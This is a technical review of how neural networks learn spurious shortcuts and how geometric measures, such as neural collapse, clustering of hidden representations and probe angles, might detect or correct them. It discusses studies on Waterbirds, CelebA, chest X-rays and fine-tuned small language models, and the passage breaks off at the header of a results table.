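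The shortcut may not be the only reason the clusters failed to collapse. The control network saw clean images, while the biased network saw corrupted ones, which are probably harder to classify even when the corruption has nothing to do with the label. Applying the same corruptions at random would have been a better control. The paper also states that its accuracy curves use test images but doesn't specify which images its collapse metrics use. This matters because collapse mainly concerns training data. The metrics also cannot show that the early clusters follow the shortcut. Among bias-aligned images, each class has only one corruption, so clustering by class or by corruption gives the same NC1.

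A short calculation shows how misleading NC1 can be here. Take two equally large classes and a network whose representation depends on the shortcut alone, at $+1$ or $-1$. If a share $\rho$ of each class conflicts with the shortcut, the class means lie at $\pm(1-2\rho)$ and the variance within each class is $4\rho(1-\rho)$, so

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{2\rho(1-\rho)}{(1-2\rho)^2}.$$

NC1 is 0.117 with 5% bias-conflicting examples and 0.010 with 0.5%. Both networks rely completely on the shortcut, but the one with more biased data appears more collapsed by class. NC1 becomes large only when bias-conflicting examples are common, as in a balanced test set, and then accuracy would also reveal the problem.

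### Supplying the shortcut during training

Wang and colleagues propose ETF-Debias, which supplies the shortcut during training so that the network learns less of it from the images. The method assigns each value of the shortcut, such as each type of corruption, a fixed vector from a simplex ETF. During training, it appends the matching vector to each image's representation, and the output layer uses both. The appended vector already predicts the label of most bias-aligned images, so these images produce smaller gradients and the bias-conflicting ones have more influence on training. An additional loss term strengthens the link between the appended vector and the shortcut. At test time, the method replaces the vector with zeros.

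Wang and colleagues tried five datasets with between 0.5% and 5% bias-conflicting training images. All five have results for 1%, shown here as accuracy in per cent on test sets designed to remove the advantage of the shortcut:

| Dataset | Label; shortcut | Ordinary training | Best rival method | ETF-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit; colour | 48.5 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object; corruption | 21.5 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
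| Biased FFHQ | age; gender | 57.1 | 73.5 | 76.5 |
| Dogs & Cats | animal; fur colour | 52.0 | 78.9 | 80.1 |
| BAR | action; place | 68.0 | 71.7 | 72.8 |

ETF-Debias came first in 15 of the 16 combinations of dataset and bias ratio, by up to 6.6 percentage points. However, it needs a shortcut label for every training image, which some of the other methods do not. Replacing the ETF vectors with random ones severely lowered accuracy, so the arrangement of the added vectors matters.

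In these experiments, ETF-Debias made the classes collapse further and improved accuracy without the shortcut. This is some evidence that a failed collapse is a warning sign. But both effects came from a single change to the training method, so it is unclear whether NC1 could rank networks that differ in other ways.

### Retraining only the last layer

Errors on bias-conflicting images could come from a network's representation or from its decision boundary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) separated the two in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds and tested them on birds against plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with the usual 95% alignment between bird and background had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on the original backgrounds and 93.7% on grey. For a network trained without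 any bias-conflicting images, the figures were 38.4% and 94%. Both networks had therefore learned to recognise the birds almost as well as one trained only on grey backgrounds, which reached 95.5%.

Their method, deep feature reweighting, makes use of this:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Discard the output layer and freeze all the others.
3. Assemble a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. For Waterbirds, the validation set provides 133 per group, or 532 images.
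4. Fit a new output layer to the frozen representations by logistic regression, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.

The penalty is necessary because ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its penultimate layer, far more than the number of images. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the last step on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. Their results, in per cent, with the average weighted by how common each group is in training:

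| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

These worst-group accuracies are close to those of group DRO, which needs group labels for the entire training set. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) used the same retraining step to compare how much core information different networks hold. Representations from ordinary training were highly competitive with those from group DRO.

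Last-layer retraining leaves the hidden representations unchanged. On any given set of inputs, NC1, class separation, the participation ratio and the share of active units are exactly the same before and after, while worst-group accuracy on CelebA rises by 41 points. A geometric test based on those quantities therefore cannot distinguish the two networks. Only quantities that involve the output weights, such as margins and boundary alignment, can change. Hidden-layer geometry could still correlate with worst-group accuracy among ordinarily trained networks, but any such correlation would depend on how people usually train the output layer.

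However, retraining the last layer does not always recover the core feature. ImageNet pretraining may explain much of the success on Waterbirds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on pairs of stacked images. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, was the shortcut. The bottom image was the core feature, and it showed another digit, an item of clothing, or a car or truck, depending on the version. When the two images always agreed in training, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new output layer could still recover the core feature well for digits and clothing, but much less well for photographs of cars and trucks. With 95% or 99% agreement, recovery was nearly as good as possible in all three versions.

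Reliance on spurious features can also arise in earlier layers. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, which raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the entire network on such images gives a share of 81.4%. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features selected from all layers.

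### An explanation by collapse

The success of deep feature reweighting is easy to explain when the new data are balanced. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar found in *Saving a Split for Last-layer Retraining can Improve Group Robustness* that retraining can also help without group labels. It even seemed to help when the held-out data were as skewed as the training data, a result called a "free lunch". Hill and colleagues set out to explain this result through neural collapse.

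The toy network with one coordinate for the bird and one for the background illustrates their hypothesis. In the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds have an average background coordinate of 0.9 and landbirds of $-0.9$, so the class means lie at $(1,\,0.9)$ and $(-1,\,-0.9)$. If training shrinks each class towards its mean, the output weights line up with $(1,\,0.9)$. A new waterbird then scores 1.9 over water but only 0.1 over land, where a little noise can cause an error. By contrast, the representations of held-out images would not have collapsed, because the network did not train on those images. Logistic regression on these representations would approach the max-margin boundary, which under some conditions ignores the shortcut.

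*Let Samples Speak* (2025) also supports the idea that the majority dominates the class means. It shows that if the spurious feature is strong enough, minority examples lie closer to the wrong class's mean than to their own class's mean. But Hill and colleagues' explanation also requires the training data to collapse and the new boundary to reach the maximum margin, and their experiments supported neither condition.

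### Measuring NC1 in large networks

Hill and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks, ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and CelebA and BERT on CivilComments and MultiNLI. Storing the two covariance matrices for NC1 would have taken between 144 and 425 gibibytes of memory, so they estimated it. For any square matrix $A$ and a random vector $z$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1,

$$\operatorname{Tr}(A)=\mathbb{E}\left[z^\top A z\right],$$

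because the products of different entries average to zero. They set $A=\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^\dagger$ and drew a random $z$. An iterative solver then approximated $x=\Sigma_B^\dagger z$, and a pass through the data gave $\Sigma_W x$. The estimate is the average of $z^\top\Sigma_W x$ over several draws, divided by the number of classes. It needs under 4 mebibytes, since neither matrix has to exist in memory.

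On all four datasets, NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant. It did not approach zero even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. Its values on the training and held-out data were within a factor of ten of each other. If collapse had occurred only on the training data, they should have differed much more. A Swin Transformer, an image network with a different architecture, gave matching results on Waterbirds and CelebA.

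The estimate is noisier than it needs to be. With two classes, $\Sigma_B$ has only one direction with any variance, and if $d$ is half the difference between the class means, NC1 is exactly

$$\mathrm{NC1}=\frac{d^\top\Sigma_W d}{2\lVert d\rVert^4}.$$

Computing this takes a few vectors of memory and no random draws. With two classes, the relative variance of Hill and colleagues' estimator cannot shrink as the number of dimensions grows, although they state that it does. Each Gaussian draw gives a product of two correlated Gaussian numbers, so with $K$ draws the standard error is at least $\sqrt{2/K}$ times the true value. That minimum is 45% for the ten draws they used on images and 82% for the three they used on text. The curves average three training runs, and noise of this size would probably not hide a steady fall towards zero, but it makes smaller differences hard to trust.

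A more serious concern is that some of the spread Hill and colleagues measured seems never to reach the output layer. They list 100,352 dimensions for ResNet-50, which is $7\times7\times2{,}048$, the size of its last feature map before the network averages over 49 positions in the image. The output layer reads only the 2,048 averages. Two photographs with a gull in different corners could have very different feature maps but nearly the same averages. The dimensions listed for BERT are likewise multiples of 768, the size of its vector for a single token, while its classifier normally reads one such vector. The vectors that the output layer does receive may therefore have been more collapsed than the representations they measured.

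An earlier workshop version of the work, in which Hill and colleagues computed NC1 directly for two smaller networks, ResNet-18 and BERT-Tiny, is a reason to take this possibility seriously. By the end of training on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, NC1 was at least ten times as high on held-out data as on training data, which indicates partial collapse. CelebA and CivilComments showed no such gap. The change of networks could also explain why the two versions' results differ.

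### Margins and group accuracy

If retraining worked by maximising the smallest margin, groups with a larger minimum margin on the held-out data should have higher test accuracy. Hill and colleagues found weak correlations between the two: 0.27 to 0.29 for the four Waterbirds groups, 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA, 0.21 to 0.50 on MultiNLI, and between $-0.14$ and 0.06 on CivilComments. Retraining also approached the max-margin boundary slowly and had not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.

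The first of these tests is weak. It covers three training runs, and if each run contributes a single point, even a correlation of 0.99 would not be statistically significant. The minimum margin is also calculated only from correctly classified examples, so a group with half its examples misclassified can have the same minimum margin as a group with no errors.

The workshop version also reported results for the average margin, which includes misclassified examples. Its correlation with group accuracy was between 0.82 and 0.93 on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, the correlation was 0.59 and 0.66 for the two bias-conflicting groups but negative for the two bias-aligned groups. It never exceeded 0.5 on CelebA or CivilComments. Average margin is the more promising of the two measures, but its correlation with accuracy is inconsistent across datasets. Computing it for each group requires the same labels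 as computing the group's accuracy.

### The rival explanation: group balance

Hill and colleagues then varied the group ratio, the number of minority examples divided by the number of majority examples. They varied it between 0.05 and 1, separately for the original training data and the retraining data, and kept the total amount of data in each stage constant. Retraining gave significant gains only when the retraining ratio was higher than the original training ratio, and it did harm when the retraining ratio was lower. Retraining at a given ratio gave about the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training at that ratio.

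The correlation between the two accuracies averaged 0.93 on Waterbirds and nearly 1 on CivilComments. It was lower on MultiNLI (0.80) and CelebA (0.74), and in one CelebA setting it dropped to 0.35. The workshop version reported more than 0.99 for CelebA, so the strength of the relationship there is uncertain. Equal groups are not always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the ratio approached 1.

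On this account, most of the free improvement from last-layer retraining disappears. When the data had the same skew in both training stages and nothing else was adjusted, retraining either lowered worst-group accuracy or changed it by no more than one standard deviation. Earlier gains on Waterbirds came from retraining on half of its balanced validation set. On CelebA and CivilComments, the comparison network had been trained with a form of class balancing that lowers its worst-group accuracy, so retraining had more room to improve it.

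Another method, automatic feature reweighting, balances the groups indirectly. It weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma\hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original network assigned to the correct class. With $\gamma=4$, an example at $\hat p=0.2$ counts about 20 times as much as one at $\hat p=0.95$. Since the network does worst on bias-conflicting examples, they get the most weight. A few combinations of balancing methods on CelebA and CivilComments still beat every ordinarily trained network by more than one standard deviation, and group balance may not explain those gains.

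### The reach of the null result

Hill and colleagues' experiments are strong evidence that collapse is not the reason last-layer retraining works on these benchmarks. They also show that a network can rely on a shortcut without collapsing, at least by their measurement. Four networks of the same kind had worst-group accuracies between 47% and 75% before retraining, and a test that flagged only collapsed networks would have missed them all.

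A lack of collapse is not a reliable warning sign either. Hill and colleagues trained some networks on data with equal groups, but they show NC1 curves only for the standard, skewed datasets. Fine-tuned networks might show the same curves without any shortcut. Wang and colleagues saw full collapse on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the difference may come from training length or the use of pretrained networks.

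NC1 could still have a graded relationship with worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues followed NC1 over time but did not compare the two across networks that rely on the shortcut to different degrees. Their result also does not refute the first part of their hypothesis. Bias-aligned examples dominate the class means whether the clusters are tight or loose, and in the four-cluster model loose clusters tilted the boundary more. They leave open how a better group ratio shifts weight from spurious to core features.

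### Collapse and fairness between groups

Fairness research has linked collapse to both better and worse treatment of groups. Hill and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who associate collapse in language models with less bias, and Lu and colleagues (2024), who find that collapse makes the representations of different groups less separable. The two findings are compatible. If all members of a class share one representation, the output layer cannot treat them differently by group, but this holds only for data whose representations have collapsed.

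Mouheb, Elbatel and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Neural Collapse in Medical Image Classification*, examined what happens on new data. In three sets of medical images, they mislabelled 25% of the sick patients in one demographic group as healthy. This fault differs from a shortcut because the labels themselves are wrong. Early in training, networks trained on the faulty labels had a higher NC1 than networks trained on clean ones. After 200 epochs, NC1 on the training images was close to zero for both, so it no longer distinguished them.

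On correctly labelled test images, the networks trained on faulty labels still had a higher NC1 and a lower F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The mislabelled group did worse in all six combinations of dataset and demographic attribute, and the other group did worse in four. Mouheb and colleagues attribute the drop to the final stage of training, when the network memorises the wrong labels and pushes similar images into opposite clusters.

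Mouheb and colleagues also trained a linear probe to recover each patient's group from the representations. Early in training, the representations held almost as much group information as the raw images. Near collapse, they held less in some cases. In a large chest X-ray dataset, for example, race became harder to recover, but sex remained easy to recover. Even with less information about race, the model still performed unequally across racial groups on the test images. The researchers suggest that white patients, who make up 78% of that dataset, still dominated the class means because the collapse was incomplete.

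## Clusters inside a class as a way to find shortcut groups

The shape of a class that has not collapsed may still be informative. If a network represents waterbirds over land differently from waterbirds over water, the class could split into two clusters, which a clustering algorithm could find without background labels. Poor performance on one of these clusters would then be a warning sign that the network relies on the background, whatever the overall spread of the class.

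### Chest drains

Doctors usually treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on CXR14, a public set of 112,120 chest X-rays labelled for 14 conditions. A radiologist who looked through the network's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The team then labelled the test set for drains and found that 80% of the pneumothorax cases had one.

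AUC is the probability that the network gives a random positive image a higher score than a random negative one. It was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain have not been treated yet, so the network did worse on the people who most need a diagnosis.

The team then tried to find the same split automatically, using k-means, an algorithm that divides points into $k$ clusters so that the squared distances to the cluster means are as small as possible:

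1. Take the feature vectors just before the network's final softmax step for all test images of one class.
2. Run k-means with $k$ equal to 2, 3, 4 and 5.
3. For each $k$, consider only clusters with more than 100 images, and choose the two whose error rates differ most.
4. Of the resulting pairs, keep the one whose centres are furthest apart.

For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. The low-error figure is close to the overall rate of 80%, so almost all the information is in the high-error cluster. Someone looking through that cluster would have had a good chance of noticing that few of its images had drains.

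The procedure failed on MURA, a set of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images with metal hardware and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease, but the clusters did not separate these two groups well. Hardware appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error cluster, while degenerative disease appeared in 12% and 8%, respectively.

K-means itself may be part of the problem. Suppose a class contains two tight groups, 2 units apart along a shortcut axis, and the rarer group makes up a share $\rho$ of the class. The class also has a bell-shaped spread of variance $v$ in some unrelated direction, such as the patient's size. Splitting by the shortcut removes $4\rho(1-\rho)$ of the variance, while cutting the unrelated spread in the middle removes $2v/\pi$. Of these two splits, k-means with $k=2$ prefers the shortcut only if

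$$v<2\pi\rho(1-\rho).$$

With $\rho=0.2$, as for the missing drains, the limit on $v$ is about 1.0. It falls to 0.30 with $\rho=0.05$, as in Waterbirds, and to 0.03 with $\rho=0.005$. The more consistently a shortcut goes with the label, the more easily the clusters form around some irrelevant variation instead of the shortcut.

### From drains to ECG cables

The AUC gap alone does not show that the network used the drains, because cases without them might be harder. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) confirmed the effect with different data and methods, and drains remain a standard test case, for example in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026). The most useful follow-up for geometry is *Slicing Through Bias*, by Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), who trained ResNet-50 networks on two chest X-ray datasets. They added a layer that compressed the penultimate layer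 to 128 dimensions while keeping what mattered for the prediction, then clustered the compressed representations. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the true label.

The networks were consistently more confident of a pneumothorax when a drain was visible. This held for both men and women, and for patients with and without a pneumothorax. This is better evidence of reliance on drains, since harder cases would not explain higher confidence in healthy lungs with a drain. Reliance on drains also helped to explain why such networks perform differently for men and women. The difference in performance was significant in the ordinary test set but not in one where both sexes had drains equally often.

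The same method suggested a shortcut that the researchers had not known about. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they looked at images from the best and worst clusters and suspected ECG cables. They then labelled 100 images from each:

| Patients | Images with cables, worst cluster | Images with cables, best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

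This is the pattern one would expect if ECG cables push the network towards a positive diagnosis. Finding it took 400 labels, far fewer than annotating a whole dataset would. But the researchers did not remove the cables from any image, and patients who need an ECG may differ in other visible ways, so the cables' influence is well supported but not proven.

### GEORGE: from clusters to retraining

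Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2022), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, turned clustering into a complete method, GEORGE, which both looks for hidden groups and tries to correct the network:

1. Train a network on the class labels in the ordinary way.
2. Take the penultimate-layer representations and reduce them to one or two dimensions. One option is UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together. The other is to keep only the coordinate perpendicular to the decision boundary.
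3. Cluster each class separately with a Gaussian mixture, which models the data as several bell-shaped clouds. Choose between 2 and 10 clusters by silhouette score, which is high when points are much closer to their own cluster than to the next one.
4. With the UMAP version, try splitting each cluster into five, and keep any small cluster that improves the score. Sohoni and colleagues added this step because standard clustering often missed small groups even when they were well separated.
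5. Treat the clusters as groups and train a new network with group DRO.

They tested GEORGE on Waterbirds, CelebA, U-MNIST and ISIC. U-MNIST contains handwritten digits, labelled as below 5 or not, with 95% of the 8s removed. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, labelled benign or malignant, and 48% of the benign ones show a brightly coloured patch. In the next table, precision is the share of a cluster that belongs to the hidden group, and recall is the share of the group that the cluster contains. GEORGE found a cluster with at least the precision and recall shown in 80% of runs on U-MNIST and in every run on the other datasets.

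| Hidden group | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 5% | 19% | 91% |
| Landbirds on water | 5% | 33% | 93% |
| Blond men (CelebA) | 6% | 14% | 88% |
| The digit 8 (U-MNIST) | 1.2% | 54% | 74% |
| Benign lesions without a patch (ISIC) | 48% | 99% | 59% |

The clusters contain most of each rare group but are far from pure. At these values, the cluster for waterbirds on land would hold about 51 of the 56, along with more than 200 waterbirds on water. Even so, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2% on Waterbirds, from 40.3% to 53.7% on CelebA and from 93.9% to 95.7% on U-MNIST. Group DRO with the true groups reached 90.7%, 89.3% and 96.8%. The paper's headline gain of 22 points on Waterbirds depends on choosing the final network with a validation set in which the rare groups are much more common.

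The ISIC results show that finding a group does not guarantee that retraining will help it. Images with and without a patch fell into different clusters over 99% of the time. The AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.922 on images without patches, and retraining on the clusters lowered the AUC on those images slightly, to 0.912. Training with the true groups gave 0.923, so the lesions in images without patches are probably harder to classify.

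### Geometry or a list of errors?

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two benchmarks with the best-known shortcuts, GEORGE clustered the images using only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary, which is the margin within one class. Sohoni and colleagues acknowledge that this comes close to selecting the images that the network got wrong or nearly wrong. The results on these two datasets are therefore evidence that low margins help to locate the rare groups, but not that the groups form distinct clouds in the hidden layer. The results on U-MNIST and ISIC are better evidence of distinct clouds.

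One reason to expect margins to work is that the output layer would be equally accurate on two groups in a class if their representations had the same distribution. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the groups are at least partly separable. Sohoni and colleagues give the example of two equally large groups with accuracies of 90% and 60%, where the second group accounts for 80% of the errors. But the gap has to exist in the data being clustered, and ordinary training can close it by fitting almost every training image. For Waterbirds and CelebA, GEORGE avoids this by starting from a network with a strong weight penalty, which fits the training set less closely.

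The accuracy on the worst cluster can also serve as a diagnostic without retraining. For the ordinary Waterbirds network it was 76.8%, closer to the true worst-group accuracy of 63.3% than the overall accuracy of 97.3% is. On CelebA, the worst-cluster accuracy was 56.7%, the true worst-group accuracy 40.3% and the overall accuracy 95.7%. These estimates correctly indicate a problem, but the test has no control. If a network with no shortcut has 97% accuracy in some class, and all its errors are among the 10% of images with the lowest margins, its accuracy on a cluster of those images is 70%. A low score on the worst cluster is therefore normal for any imperfect network when the clusters follow the margin.

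Sohoni and colleagues found much better groups on CelebA when they replaced the network's own representations with embeddings from BiT, a network trained on a very large collection of other images. Clustering these embeddings produced a cluster for blond men with 93% precision and 68% recall. Retraining with the new clusters gave a worst-group accuracy of 87.3%, close to the result with true groups. On the other three datasets, BiT did worse than the original features. The silhouette score, which measures how neatly the points cluster, was a poor guide to which features gave the relevant clusters, because it was lower for BiT on every dataset, including CelebA.

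### Subgroup discovery with outside features

BiT embeddings describe what is in an image, whatever the classifier under test does with it. DOMINO, a widely used method for subgroup discovery, combines such outside features with the classifier's output. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, applied a version of it to medical images. For each image it takes an embedding $z$ from CLIP, a general model of images and text, and the classifier's predicted probabilities $\hat y$. It then fits 15 subgroups $S_j$ by maximising the likelihood of the data, with each subgroup contributing

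$$P(S_j)\,P(z\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y\mid S_j)^{\gamma}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes the subgroups depend more on the classifier's output and less on the image.

Bissoto and colleagues added two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each appeared in a share $p$ of the positive images and $1-p$ of the negative ones, with $p$ between 0.6 and 0.8. They treated the lines as known and the tag as hidden. Comparing images with and without lines missed most of the difference in accuracy, whereas the purer subgroups from DOMINO closely matched the accuracy of the true groups. But these correlations are much weaker than the 95% in Waterbirds, so every combination of tag and label was common enough to find.

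On real images, the method found groups of chest X-rays on which the classifier was less than 60% accurate, while its accuracy on most groups was around 90%. Accuracy differed much less between groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age and sex. This comparison is biased in DOMINO's favour, because Bissoto and colleagues averaged each image's score over all its recorded attributes, which narrows the range. The discovered groups did not correspond to patients' sex, age or ethnicity, so it is unclear what the images in each group had in common.

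The most extreme result was a group of 738 skin lesions with 5% accuracy. All but 17 were benign, so the classifier must have labeled nearly all of them malignant. With $\gamma=50$, the setting for this dataset, the classifier's output strongly influenced the grouping. A cluster made up only of malignant predictions would have very low accuracy wherever malignant lesions are rare, even if the classifier used no shortcut.

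Impure groups can still be useful for training. *SAGE* (2026) clusters CLIP embeddings within each class and reports that its clusters matched the spurious attribute less well on one dataset, MetaShift. It still had the best worst-group accuracy there of the methods compared. Better accuracy after retraining is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right groups.

### Grouping by difficulty

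If margins largely explain why clustering finds these groups, one can skip the clustering and group examples by whether the network classifies them correctly. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) does this with a neural classification tree. After a first round of training, correctly classified examples of each class go to an "easy" branch and the others to a "hard" branch. The next round trains a separate output for each branch, and the process can repeat. At test time, the branch with the highest output gives both the predicted class and the group to which the network assigns the image.

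The method assumes that the network learns the shortcut first. Suppose its early predictions follow the shortcut except in a share $\epsilon$ of cases, and a share $\rho$ of examples conflict with the shortcut. Garg and colleagues show that the share of bias-conflicting examples among the errors is

$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\rho}{\epsilon(1-\rho)+(1-\epsilon)\rho}.$$

With $\rho=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, this is 72%. The result is sensitive to the assumption, however, and falls to 32% with $\epsilon=0.1$.

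In the experiments, the hard branches received 82% of landbirds on water, 74% of waterbirds on land, 73% of blond men and 71% of the 8s in U-MNIST, but only 47% of benign lesions without a patch. They also received some majority examples. If all the majority examples missing from the easy branch went to the hard branch of the same class, with groups in the same proportions as in the training set, landbirds on water would make up 36% of their hard branch, waterbirds on land 27% and blond men 15%. GEORGE's clusters were about equally impure.

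Worst-group accuracy was nevertheless much higher than GEORGE's on Waterbirds (88.0% against 76.2%) and CelebA (86.1% against 53.7%), though lower on U-MNIST (93.7% against 95.7%). Purer groups probably do not explain the improvement. Garg and colleagues copied GEORGE's scores from the original paper, so the training procedures differ as well. Another method they list, which clusters heat maps of the image regions behind each prediction, reached 92.5% on Waterbirds. GEORGE is now mainly of historical interest as a way to correct networks.

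The main weakness, which Garg and colleagues acknowledge, is that their method cannot isolate minority examples whose features are easy to learn, because the network classifies those examples correctly. Severe class imbalance worsens the problem, because even a small fraction of a huge easy group can outnumber the true minority in a hard branch.

Methods that rely on early errors must also choose when to measure them, because a network that trains for long enough gets nearly every training example right. Researchers usually make that choice with group labels. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead waits until training has finished and applies a fixed perturbation to the inputs. Predictions flip far more often for bias-conflicting examples than for others, presumably because the network has fitted them one by one instead of by a shared rule. Rebalancing the Waterbirds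 training data with this signal raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using the true groups.

### Shortcuts that the data offers

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023) take a different approach that doesn't use the classifier. In *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, they train a separate model to compress each image into 10 or 32 numbers and reconstruct it from them. A penalty encourages the numbers to vary independently, so that each may come to represent one property, such as colour or size.

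They rank these dimensions by how well they predict the label, using two measures. One is the largest Wasserstein distance between any two classes, which is roughly how far the values of one class would have to shift to match the other's. The other is the sum of the absolute weights on each dimension in a linear classifier trained on these dimensions. A person then varies one dimension at a time, looks at how the reconstructed image changes, and decides whether the property that changes is a legitimate feature or a shortcut.

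Müller and colleagues tried six datasets, and in each one a shortcut was among the top three dimensions by both measures. These shortcuts included the background in Waterbirds, gender in CelebA and the silence at the start of recordings of real and fake speech. In photographs of lemons labelled by quality, bad lemons mostly appeared in close-up and good ones at a distance, a shortcut that they believe was unknown before the method found it. Because every dataset had a shortcut, the tests do not show how often a judge would see one where none exists. The dimensions can also mix properties. In chest X-rays for detecting COVID-19, the patient's position changed together with the appearance of the lungs.

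The ranking lists shortcuts that a network could use. It is calculated without the network, so it would be the same for one that relies entirely on the background and one that ignores it. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, first searches the data for attributes that correlate with the label, then separately tests which of them the classifier relies on.

### Variety without a shortcut, and shortcuts without a cluster

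Clusters in the classifier's own hidden layer bear more directly on whether it relies on a shortcut than an inventory of the data does, but they can still lead to both false alarms and missed shortcuts. A false alarm occurs when a cluster reflects ordinary variety within the class. The toy network that encodes the background but gives it no weight has two perfectly distinct clusters in each class, yet it doesn't rely on the background. Requiring low accuracy as well as a separate cluster would rule out this case, but not all false alarms. In 60% of runs on U-MNIST, GEORGE split the 7s into two styles, sometimes isolating those written with a crossbar. Accuracy on the crossed 7s was below 90%, a real weakness unrelated to any shortcut. On ISIC, GEORGE often separated out the benign lesions that had needed a biopsy, which doctors also find difficult.

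Clustering is most likely to miss a shortcut when nearly every image in the class contains it. If every waterbird in the data is over water, the class has no second group to find, however completely the network relies on the background. If a few waterbirds are on land, the second group exists but may be too small to find. The procedure of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ignores clusters of 100 images or fewer, so it could never return a cluster containing only the 56 waterbirds on land. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that a tool for clustering heat maps also worked poorly when groups were severely imbalanced. The exceptions may not form a cluster at all, since *Let Samples Speak* observes that examples affected by spurious features tend to be scattered in the learned feature space.

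Data from a second context can reveal such a shortcut. *Cluster Paths* (2025) describes a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs in images with a coloured patch, mostly red for cats and blue for dogs. Clusters in its hidden layers divided the images almost entirely by patch colour. In images like the training data, patch colour usually matches the animal, so the clusters would look like those of a good classifier. A second test set with random patch colours exposed the shortcut, but the researchers could build that set only because they already knew about the patch.

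## The angle between task and shortcut directions in language models

Researchers can use clustering to look for shortcuts that nobody has named. When they already know the shortcut, they can instead test whether the network represents it along the same direction as the label. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tests this idea on two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The proposed warning sign is a small angle between a linear probe for the label and one for the shortcut.

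### Capitals, prefixes and shared words

Singh studied three shortcuts by fine-tuning both models as text classifiers. Singh planted two in SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. In one version, negative sentences are in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. In the other, positive sentences start with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". The third shortcut occurs naturally in MultiNLI, which Singh reduced to two labels, entailment and everything else. A model can guess entailment whenever the second sentence reuses many words from the first.

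The bias ratio is the share of training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. In SST-2, the remaining examples are unchanged. Singh reports a robustness gap, which is accuracy on a test set where the shortcut always works minus accuracy on one where it is absent (SST-2) or uninformative (MultiNLI).

At every tenth of the training run, Singh averaged each layer's activations over all the tokens of a text and fitted the two probes. With $w_c$ for the weights of the label probe and $w_s$ for those of the shortcut probe, the measure is

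$$\mathrm{CDRE}=\frac{|w_c\cdot w_s|}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert},$$

the absolute cosine between them. The initials stand for correlation-dependent representational entanglement.

This angle differs from decodability, which is the accuracy of the shortcut probe alone. The prefix probes were perfect or nearly perfect, but a network can store a prefix without using it. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does the most harm when its direction aligns with the label's direction in the deeper layers.

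### Cosines that do not rank the gaps

Capital letters reduced accuracy the most. As the bias ratio rose from 0% to 99%, Llama's accuracy on unmodified sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0% and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. At 90% bias, the gaps were already 14.4 and 17.4 points.

Singh reports cosines from two sets of runs at 99% bias. One set is from the sweep over bias ratios, which used 2,000 training examples for SST-2. The other is the baseline for a later experiment with a training penalty, and it used 10,000. The sweep cosines below are approximate ranges over training, read from Singh's plots.

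| Shortcut | Model | Gap, sweep | Cosine, sweep | Gap, penalty baseline | Cosine, penalty baseline |
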